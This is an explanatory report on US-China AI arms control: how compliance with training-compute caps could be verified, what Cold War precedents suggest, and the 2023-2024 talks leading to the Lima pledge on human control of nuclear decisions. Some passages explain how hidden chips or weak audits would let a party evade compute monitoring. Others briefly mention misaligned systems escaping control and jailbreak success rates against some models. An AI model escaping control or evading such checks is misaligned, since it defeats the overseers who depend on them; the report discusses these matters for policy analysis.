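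*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies to AI a theory of arms control by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. In their theory, a government has to look inside a rival's program to check that it is complying, and what it learns there may help it win a war. The problem is smallest when inspectors can easily tell the weapon from civilian goods and little else depends on the same technology, as with missile silos. AI meets neither condition, so inspectors would have to look into much of the economy as well as the armed forces. The paper concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

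Negotiators can sometimes avoid this problem by limiting something visible instead. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles, whatever warheads they carried, because the warheads would have been harder to check. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments worried about swarms of small armed drones could likewise ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. This approach fails for software that outsiders cannot observe, including any AI in nuclear command and control. There, each government would have to rely on the other's interest in keeping a human in charge.

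### What an inspector would count

According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, SALT I followed intensive research into ways to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory. American analysts could count Soviet silos in satellite photographs because the silos stayed in one place. AI also has several things that could be counted, but none as conveniently as silos.

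| What an agreement limits | How the other side would count it | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers, as in SALT I | Satellite photographs of silos and shipyards | The number of warheads on each missile |
| AI chips | Factory and sales records, then checks on site | Smuggled chips and many chips sold before the agreement |
| Data centers | Satellite images of cooling equipment, and electricity records | Small sites, and what the chips in a known site are doing |
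| Training runs | Logs of chip use, power meters and partial reruns | Runs on hidden chips |
| Copies of a model's weights | No reliable method | Nearly everything, because a copy may fit on a few disks |

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent to weights, because a country that stole a missile's design would still have to build the missile.

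Chips are the closest equivalent to launchers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors.

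Installed chips are harder to find, partly because they are not radioactive, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out. Koopmanschap and Barten examine what a satellite could see at sites of different sizes, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. They write that if the owner is deliberately hiding the chips, inspectors cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

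An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a long training run. At that rate, 10,000 of them would take nine or ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would take about a month. The value of an inspection system therefore depends on how much computing a dangerous model requires.

### Can anyone verify training compute?

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 for verifying AI agreements rely on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in two. Inspectors must confirm that declared chips are doing what their owner says, and that nobody has a large collection of undeclared ones. The report describes six methods that could each provide separate evidence. One uses security features inside the chips to record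 what they do, another uses attached devices to intercept the data passing between chips, and a third uses sensors to measure how much power they draw. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and espionage. Governments could start on those three fairly soon, but engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of the equipment for the others.

In the simplest check, an operator adds up all the work its chips have done, repeats some of it to show that the records are true, and compares the total with what the chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, there was no room for a secret training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have used 50% more. This could make an honest company look as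 if it were cheating, or let a dishonest one explain away a real gap.

Inspectors would also need to watch continuously because, as Lamberth and Scharre observe, a country could change its software as soon as they left, much faster than it could build a missile. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), would therefore gather nearly all AI chips into monitored sites. Monitoring on this scale has precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union's successors carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of START I, a later missile treaty. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

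Koopmanschap and Barten list four draft agreements that would cap the size of training runs, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A disclosure by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has made choosing a cap look harder. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. By Stanford's estimate, Google's Gemini Ultra had used 5 × 10²⁵ in 2023, and it was far less capable. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

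Banning training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would not have stopped most of these models, although both drafts that propose this ban would also require a license above 10²⁵. A ban above 10²⁴ would almost certainly have stopped them, but 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in about a month, in a building that might look like a supermarket from above. The only cap that inspectors can enforce with confidence may therefore be too loose to matter, because a tighter one may be too easy to evade.

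The day after Kaplan's post, backslashN (2026) called the figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, in a note on the forum LessWrong titled *backslashN's Shortform*. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that how bad the news is depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more. Kaplan also still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A country that hid enough chips for one training run might not have the many more needed to discover better methods.

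Some researchers would limit AI research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check such limits, and acknowledges that its findings could also help evaders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan is interested but warns that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss is also harder to check than the number of missile silos, because someone has to run the model to measure it.

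Even a good inspection system might work only for a limited time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. The later one of them secretly resumes, the more chips it has, so it advances faster and the other country has less time to notice and respond. In Gan's example, the weaker country begins six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but fewer than six if it cheated two years later. Cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until about month 19, or about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the beginning.

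Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers these numbers as an illustration rather than a forecast. They also leave out the military disadvantage of letting a rival look inside. But the reasoning is sound, and it counts against long pauses such as Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to halt frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Limits on new chips would presumably help, since the growing stock of chips shortens the warning time. SALT I similarly froze the number of launchers, which kept the number available to a cheater from growing.

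### Private companies and their secrets

McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that governments have always tightly controlled nuclear weapons, whereas private industry has much more influence over the safety of AI. Sullivan concludes that many more people have to take part in the talks. Inspection is still possible under private ownership. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial chemical plants, and the US government already tells American companies which chips they may sell to China.

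A greater difficulty is that AI companies keep secrets from one another as well as from foreign governments. METR, which evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A company that withholds such material from American readers would be very reluctant to show it to Chinese inspectors.

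Still, METR saw the evidence, even if its readers did not. A treaty could work the same way if both governments trusted the inspectors. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Beijing would have no reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company, but the arrangement would at least give both countries some experience of how such inspections work.

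In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record every job their chips perform, so that auditors can see how much computing goes into making models more capable. They acknowledge that a determined company could cheat the basic version, but think stronger audits could reduce the error to about 6 percent. If that error applied to all of a company's computing, one with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could hide the work of 60,000, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. Such audits could show whether a company had broadly slowed down, but could not rule out that it had trained one model in secret.

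### Terrorists, runaway systems and models anyone can download

Cold War negotiators mostly dealt with states that threatened other states, and Sullivan is right that AI adds other dangers. The difference is smaller for terrorism, because both superpowers also wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from third parties. The two governments have a similar interest today. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in May 2026 of a protocol with China to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Xiao, the deputy director of CISS, also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

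The motive for controlling AI is therefore similar to the motive for controlling nuclear weapons, but the means of control are weaker. Uranium is scarce and a bomb is hard to build, whereas many AI systems are easy to reproduce once someone has paid for the original work. Lamberth and Scharre found that open equivalents of two OpenAI systems, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals.

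Chinese models may also be catching up with American ones. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic warned in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories could narrow the gap to a few months by using loopholes in the export controls, computers abroad and the output of American models. That would support one half of Kissinger and Allison's premise, that there were two AI superpowers, and near equality helped make SALT possible. But they also expected the two countries to have the most dangerous work to themselves for a while. Once a company publishes a model's weights, people in every country can run it, and no agreement between Washington and Beijing can recall it.

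The two governments could still act before open models are released, since they can regulate the companies that make the leading ones. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, Casper sees the two countries' interests in overseeing such models converging. China showed some sign of this in September 2025, when it warned in an official safety framework that open models make misuse easier to spread. But open models have won Chinese companies users around the world, and Beijing would lose some of the influence this brings if it held the models back.

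The nuclear precedent is a poorer fit for a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, because governments may not know how to stop it from escaping even if they want to. Exchanging warnings and methods for testing models would resemble cooperation between aviation regulators more than a limit on missiles.

### Disagreement about how far AI will go

Some experts expect AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies, and others expect machines far beyond human ability within a few years. Sullivan says that with nuclear weapons, by contrast, "you basically knew what you were dealing with". This was truer in 1972 than in 1945. Within a decade of Hiroshima, the United States had tested a bomb about a thousand times as powerful, and missiles with multiple warheads later upset calculations that negotiators had based on missiles with one.

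The disagreement over AI is nonetheless a serious obstacle, because either view can be a reason to refuse limits. A government that expects AI to be an ordinary technology sees little danger to justify them, while one that expects an overwhelming weapon may be frightened but also want to build it first. Kissinger and Allison assumed that the possibility of catastrophe would draw the United States and China together, but it could just as well make them race.

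Older treaties show that a rule can fail when negotiators misjudge a technology. The Hague Convention of 1907 protected only "undefended" cities from bombing, because its drafters did not foresee how poorly cities could defend themselves against aircraft. The later ban on blinding lasers covered lasers specifically designed to blind people and set no limit on power, so improvements in the technology did not make it obsolete. Lamberth and Scharre add that it can be easier to ban a weapon before armed forces depend on it. Both lessons favor early agreements about what AI may do, such as a ban on letting it launch nuclear weapons. A threshold for training compute, such as 10²⁶ operations, would need frequent revision. SALT I had a term of only five years and a commission that met regularly, and an agreement on AI would probably need something similar on a shorter schedule.

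### Asking for help while withholding chips

A month after Kissinger and Allison's article, The Strategist raised a difficulty that the article had ignored. Washington would be asking Beijing to help build a new nonproliferation system while using export controls to stop China from acquiring advanced AI. The Strategist argued that Beijing was unlikely to agree. It distinguished containing a rival, as the United States had tried to do with the Soviet Union, from containing a dangerous technology, which requires the rival's help.

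The Cold War is a partial precedent for negotiating arms control while restricting technology sales. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran a committee, known as CoCom, that restricted sales of militarily useful technology, including advanced computers, to the Soviet bloc. They kept the embargo in place while Nixon and Kissinger negotiated SALT. Moscow disliked the embargo but signed the agreements because it wanted the limits for its own reasons.

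The parallel is imperfect, because the Soviet Union could build its own missiles and the embargo did not determine how many it had. American controls restrict China's access to the chips that an AI agreement would count. If Beijing accepted a cap on computing while those controls remained, it might be agreeing to stay behind. China is therefore more likely to accept measures that do not depend on who has more chips, such as human control of nuclear weapons or common tests for models that might help someone make a virus.

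The controls may also make verification harder in the long run. Inspectors would benefit if a few companies made all the important parts. But *The Window Before the Workarounds*, from China Focus, says the Biden administration's controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that they must not rely on another power for any technology critical to national security. If China builds a complete chip industry of its own, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories, and Washington will learn less from its allies' sales records.

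Singer (2026), in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, says Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises, as it did in 2024. Supporters of the controls can argue that China could use the chips immediately, while Washington could not easily check whether China had kept its promises. Baker and colleagues suggest a more promising exchange. If equipment could verify how a buyer used its chips, Washington could allow sales for civilian purposes and keep prohibiting military ones. That would give Beijing a reason to accept verification, but engineers would first have to make the equipment work.

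### Smaller Cold War precedents

The summit that produced SALT I in May 1972 also produced the Incidents at Sea Agreement. American and Soviet warships had been following and harassing each other, and an accidental collision could have started a fight. The agreement required captains to keep clear of one another, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks, but it did not limit the number of ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints.

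Lamberth and Scharre propose a similar agreement for autonomous vessels. Each country could write its own software as long as its ships behaved predictably around others, and the other side's sailors could see whether they did. This avoids most of Sullivan's objections, because it requires no inspection of code and needs only the navies' consent. But a software update could still change a ship's behavior overnight, and the agreement would not cover frontier models. Either country could also cancel the annual meetings, as China cancelled talks with the United States on safety at sea in August 2022, when the two countries particularly needed them.

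*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, *Foreign Affairs*, April 2026) relies on a different precedent, in which American scientists described nuclear safety technology to the Soviet Union. Knight and Singer want Washington and Beijing to share ways of testing AI but keep the results and the most sensitive techniques to themselves. In one kind of test, researchers in a secure laboratory try to make a harmless substitute for a dangerous substance, some with an AI system's help and some without. The two countries could compare how they run such experiments safely without revealing how an expert gets useful answers from the model.

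Americans have a selfish reason to want cooperation with China on AI safeguards. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which common tricks for getting around safeguards produced harmful answers from models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American systems. But safety work can also make a rival stronger. Training a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the same warning while recommending the nuclear locks as a precedent. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk depends on the subject. Knight and Singer would discuss outside protections, such as filters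 that block dangerous requests, and exclude anything that requires access to a model's inner workings. That boundary is sensible, although filters offer little protection once someone has downloaded a model's weights and can run it without the filters.

Their plan also needs a capable partner. Knight and Singer say China still lacks the technical organizations to measure catastrophic risks as thoroughly as the United States does, and has focused on politically sensitive content. Cooperation might begin with work each country does at home. Sheehan's (2026) *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* calls a version of this approach "AI safety in parallel" and describes it as modest and pragmatic.

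McNamara draws on another Cold War idea, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one country takes a small voluntary step and keeps inviting its rivals to match it. This requires no trust at the start, and a government can stop if others do not respond. He thinks the European Union might be the most willing to begin, since it is behind in AI and less interested in military advantage. For the same reasons, its restraint would do little to ease the pressure on Washington or Beijing, which would still be watching each other.

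## Official talks under Biden, 2023 to 2024

A month after Kissinger and Allison urged Biden and Xi to talk privately about AI, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks on it. Over the following year, their officials met once to discuss AI, in Geneva, and the presidents agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons.

### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at a country estate in Woodside, California, during the Asia-Pacific summit in nearby San Francisco. China resumed the military contacts it had cut off after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, including talks on safety at sea, and promised to help fight the fentanyl trade. AI was a new topic, and Biden told reporters afterward that the two sides would "get our experts together" to discuss its risks, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023).

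In a 2026 PBS interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, Sullivan said that he and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, had worked out the proposal for talks and put it to the two presidents. Wang had discussed AI with Kissinger in July.

The two governments described the agreement differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the talks were meant to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve safety. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced only that there would be government talks on AI and did not mention risk. In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) found China's full statement vaguer than the American one. The Chinese statement listed AI among subjects, such as counternarcotics, on which the governments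 should cooperate through new or existing channels.

The American wording limited the talks to the dangers of the most capable AI systems, while the Chinese wording was broad enough to cover any AI issue, including access to American chips. Six months later, the two delegations disagreed about what the talks should cover.

Sheehan, who wrote the AI part of the commentary, called the agreement modest. He advised Washington to find out which Chinese agency would be in charge, because the Cyberspace Administration wrote China's AI regulations while the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Britain's AI safety summit that month, and the two had different concerns. He also advised putting the exchange of good practices ahead of binding agreements, since each country would control its own companies mainly through its own laws. His colleague Isaac Kardon observed that Beijing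 had a habit of suspending military contacts to show displeasure and later offering to resume them as a concession, and a new channel on AI would be just as easy to suspend.

Kissinger died at his home in Connecticut on 29 November, two weeks after the summit. By then the presidents had agreed to official talks, but none had taken place.

### Geneva, May 2024

The talks opened on 14 May 2024 in a Geneva hotel. They lasted seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The other American delegates came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson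 on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).

Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting for China. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese readout, which lists officials from the science and industry ministries, the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning commission and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The readout names only Yang as chair, although Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) reported that American officials had expected the planning commission, which oversees industrial policy, to share the lead with the foreign ministry.

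A press report summarized in the Benton Institute's *A New Diplomatic Strategy Emerges as Artificial Intelligence Grows* described the meeting as the first tentative arms control talks on AI, and cited nuclear command and control as an example of what the two sides might put off limits. The delegations did not quite fit that description, because neither government listed its defense ministry among the participants, and Asia Society's 2026 analysis *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither put its arms control officials in charge.

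Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and did not expect specific results. They ruled out joint research and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Keaten reported for the Associated Press in *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2024) that the officials also planned to explain how the United States was handling the risks at home, through voluntary commitments from leading companies and required safety tests.

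The Chinese side was more interested in who would write the world's rules for AI, and in American restrictions. According to Geopolitechs, most Chinese experts cared chiefly about their country's right to develop AI and how far US export controls would go. Some thought China already regulated AI better than the United States did and had little to learn from the Americans. The American team had come to discuss a danger that did not greatly worry the Chinese, and had announced beforehand that it would not negotiate over US restrictions, the subject the Chinese cared about most.

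After the talks, each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but did not say what misuse it meant. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions. It also wanted the United Nations to play the leading role in governing AI. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that this could sideline the United States. The Japan Times reported that both delegations had stressed a shared wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer, though neither government's readout mentions nuclear weapons.

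### Why the meeting disappointed

The fullest account of what went wrong appeared two years later in a Los Angeles Times report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Four attendees said that the American delegation arrived with high hopes but soon lost them. The Chinese officials treated the danger of AI escaping human control as academic and quickly turned the discussion to export controls. The Americans' high hopes seem inconsistent with the lower expectations that American officials expressed to the press beforehand. The officials may have played down their expectations in public, or the four attendees may remember more optimism than there was.

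Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames mismatched delegations, saying that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. Asia Society argues that both governments relied on generalists who had neither the technical knowledge nor the authority to deal with frontier models. The published delegation lists do not settle which account is right. China's delegation included officials from two technical ministries and the country's internet regulator, but Yang's department handled relations with the United States as a whole. An official with that job would naturally see AI as one more dispute, alongside Taiwan and tariffs.

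Better-matched experts would still have faced the disagreement over chips, and Chinese officials had their own reasons for caution. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that they tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought they took runaway AI less seriously because China was focused on using AI in its economy. In his view, Xi and Wang Yi sincerely believed that the two countries had to cooperate but felt much less urgency than the Americans.

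Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was ever uninterested in the most advanced AI or ignorant of its risks. He says China had fallen behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen a different path. If he is right, the Chinese officials at Geneva may have understood the American warnings but seen no advantage in acting on them while their country was behind. No Chinese participant has publicly given a comparable account.

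In his January 2026 essay, Sullivan concedes that the meeting produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. He does not name those areas. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, describes the meeting as a useful precedent and suggests that the next one focus on human control of nuclear weapons.

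### The second round that did not take place

Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to the Chinese press release, which Geopolitechs translated in *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), they agreed to arrange, in due course, a video call between regional military commanders and a second round of the AI dialogue. The commanders spoke in September, but the second round of AI talks did not take place while Biden was in office.

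Neither government is known to have explained why. The American election was ten weeks away when Wang and Sullivan met, and Chinese officials may have preferred to wait for the winner. Both sides may also have decided that the nuclear statement, which they were already negotiating through Sullivan's channel, was a better use of the remaining time. Beijing's follow-through on the commanders' call suggests that it was willing to keep its other promises from that meeting, so poor relations are probably not the whole explanation.

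### What the presidents said in Lima

Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It also records that they stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly.

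The two governments signed no document, and each published its own summary. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the nuclear sentence in almost the same words as the American summary, but omits the sentence on military AI and a passage on addressing AI's risks and making it safer. A ministry spokesperson supplied both a few hours later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Beijing had therefore accepted all of the American text but emphasized only the part about nuclear weapons. The two governments had described their agreement at Woodside in different terms, so their closely matching wording on the nuclear point in Lima suggests that their officials had negotiated that sentence word by word.

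The sentence does not mention AI, although both governments placed it in a passage about AI. It covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, leaving out nearly everything that leads up to that decision or follows from it.

The Lima statement's most important omission is early warning. Each country remains free to let an AI system study radar and satellite data and report that an attack is under way. A human would then have to decide what to do, perhaps within minutes. A president who acted on the report without being able to check it would still be complying fully with the statement. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, partly because the system showed only a handful of them and he thought a real attack would involve many more. An officer relying on an AI system that gave no reasons for its conclusion would find it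 harder to make such a judgment. Kissinger had raised the same problem with Ted Koppel in 2023.

The statement also leaves out targeting, so an AI system could still choose what to strike, draw up the options a leader sees, or guide a missile after launch. It covers conventional weapons only in its general remark about prudence. These weapons matter even for nuclear war, because an autonomous drone or submarine that attacked the other side's nuclear forces by mistake could provoke a decision to use nuclear weapons, which the two presidents wanted to keep under human control.

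Biden and Xi also did not define human control. A leader who ordered in peacetime that missiles should launch whenever certain sensors detected an attack could argue that a human had made the decision. They did not provide for verification either, so each country has to rely on the other's reluctance to hand such a decision to a machine. That reluctance is probably strong, but it existed before Lima.

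Some later descriptions overstate the agreement's scope. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would also exclude it from warning and communications. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites Lima as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch, although the presidents mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

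Sullivan told reporters in Lima that nobody had been about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He was concerned about the long-term risk that two countries with large nuclear arsenals and advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He wanted to start with a basic principle and build from there.

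A reporter asked whether this meant arms control. Sullivan said no, because arms control concerns how many weapons countries have and where they deploy them, while he was talking about reducing the risk of mistakes. The Lima statement is not arms control by his definition, since it does not address the size of China's arsenal. That arsenal had grown from an estimated 410 warheads in 2023 to about 500 in January 2024, compared with 3,708 in the American stockpile, according to figures cited by RSIS. The statement is, however, a small arms control measure by Donald Brennan's wider 1960 definition.

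The Lima agreement that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms mattered mainly because China had never said this before, as NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reported. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from one of the laboratories responsible for American nuclear weapons, calls the results of the official talks modest and Lima the most significant of them. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported that it was unclear even then whether anything would follow. When Sullivan was asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not."

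### Where the nuclear pledge came from

The United States had been looking for partners for this promise since before the *Foreign Affairs* article appeared, as Schmidt's commission had urged in 2021. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment than the Lima statement, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". "Informing" covers early warning and intelligence, and "executing" covers what happens after the order.

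In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague on military AI, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, Bonnie Jenkins, proposed 12 nonbinding norms. One was that humans should always control the launch of nuclear weapons, according to an article that year by the consultant Anja Manuel, who called the norms a great but limited start. Sullivan raised the subject again on 2 June in a speech to the Arms Control Association (Responsible Statecraft, *US ready for nuclear talks with Russia and China ‘without preconditions’*, 2023). He suggested that the nuclear powers might agree to keep "a human in the loop" for the command and use of their weapons, according to the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Kissinger had not yet gone to Beijing, and the article he and Allison published four months later did not propose such a pledge.

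By November 2023, 45 countries had joined the American declaration on military AI, but only after the State Department removed the passage on nuclear weapons. China had not joined even this weaker version. Two days before the Woodside summit, Jenkins said that many governments had welcomed the nuclear passage, but that the subject needed much more discussion and she did not want it to become a "stumbling block", Breaking Defense reported.

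At the same time, the White House was pursuing the idea with China directly. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense before the summit that American officials wanted to discuss limiting AI's role in nuclear command and control. The South China Morning Post reported on 11 November that Biden and Xi were about to pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Several experts doubted that either country would accept a binding ban, and the presidents announced only talks. The newspaper was wrong about autonomous weapons and the timing, but it had correctly identified something officials were discussing. Sullivan indirectly confirmed this in Lima when a reporter asked whether China's position had moved and he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside."

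The United States kept asking China to match its commitment in 2024, and a State Department official did so publicly in early May. On the day of the Geneva talks, Paul Scharre, one of the two scholars who compared past attempts at arms control, told the Associated Press that strict human control over nuclear weapons seemed "a low bar to clear" (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). In October Biden restated the prohibition for the American government in a national security memorandum (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). The United States was therefore promising nothing new by the time of the Lima meeting, because it had already bound itself to more than it was asking of China.

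### Why it took a year

In his essay, Sullivan gives three reasons why China was slow to make a promise that seemed easy to make. Chinese officials are skeptical of any American proposal to reduce risk. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. And talks between Washington and Beijing on AI and nuclear weapons would open a visible gap between China and Russia while Beijing was supporting Russia's defense industry during the war in Ukraine. He concludes that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit".

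Sullivan's account is one-sided. He ran the American side of the negotiation, he wanted the Trump administration to continue it, and making the bargaining sound hard makes the result look better. But other evidence supports his account. In July 2024 China suspended its separate talks with the United States on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. In September it declined to endorse a document from a military AI conference in Seoul that included the principle of human control of nuclear weapons. It accepted the same principle in Lima two months later. When a reporter pointed this out, Sullivan said he could not speak for China's decision-making.

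China may have made the statement in Lima after not signing in Seoul because of who else was involved. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China's diplomacy on military AI was largely about countering American efforts to set the standards. By signing in Seoul, China would have joined dozens of countries in supporting a text that suited Washington. In Lima, Xi made the statement as Biden's equal and gave a departing president a success while conceding little. This is an inference from the timing, since no Chinese official is known to have explained the decision.

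Sullivan writes in the essay that the negotiation took more than a year, but he told PBS that it took nearly a year. Lima came one year and one day after Woodside, so the longer account means the negotiation began before Woodside, which fits the press reports of November 2023, while the shorter one means it began just after. The longer account seems more likely, although at Woodside there may have been only a proposal and no real bargaining.

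Biden made no concession on chips to get the statement. In Lima, Xi complained about the export controls, using the administration's own phrase, "small yard, high fences", and Biden defended the policy. The dispute over chips had dominated the Geneva talks, but it did not prevent an agreement on nuclear decisions, which does not disadvantage China for having fewer chips.

### Measured against the article

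The article's proposals for the two countries ranged from a first conversation to formal negotiations. By the time Biden left office in January 2025, the two governments had held that first conversation and carried out parts of some other proposals.

| What Kissinger and Allison proposed | What had happened by January 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi talk about AI around the San Francisco summit | They discussed it at Woodside and agreed to government talks | Done |
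| Each president gives his own assessment of the risks | Officials exchanged views at Geneva, but what the presidents told each other is not public | Partly done |
| Each explains what his country is doing to prevent catastrophic uses | Officials described their governments' measures at Geneva | Partly done |
| Each explains how he keeps his companies from exporting risks | No public record of a discussion | Not done, as far as is known |
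| The presidents create a joint advisory group of scientists and others | Officials met once and created no such group | Not done |
| The two countries agree on limits for the most dangerous uses | One statement on the decision to use nuclear weapons, without verification | Partly done |
| Formal negotiations follow | None | Not done |

The governments made a promise in the Lima statement, which was more than Kissinger and Allison had asked for at this stage in their article. But they made little progress on the questions the two men had wanted the presidents to discuss first.

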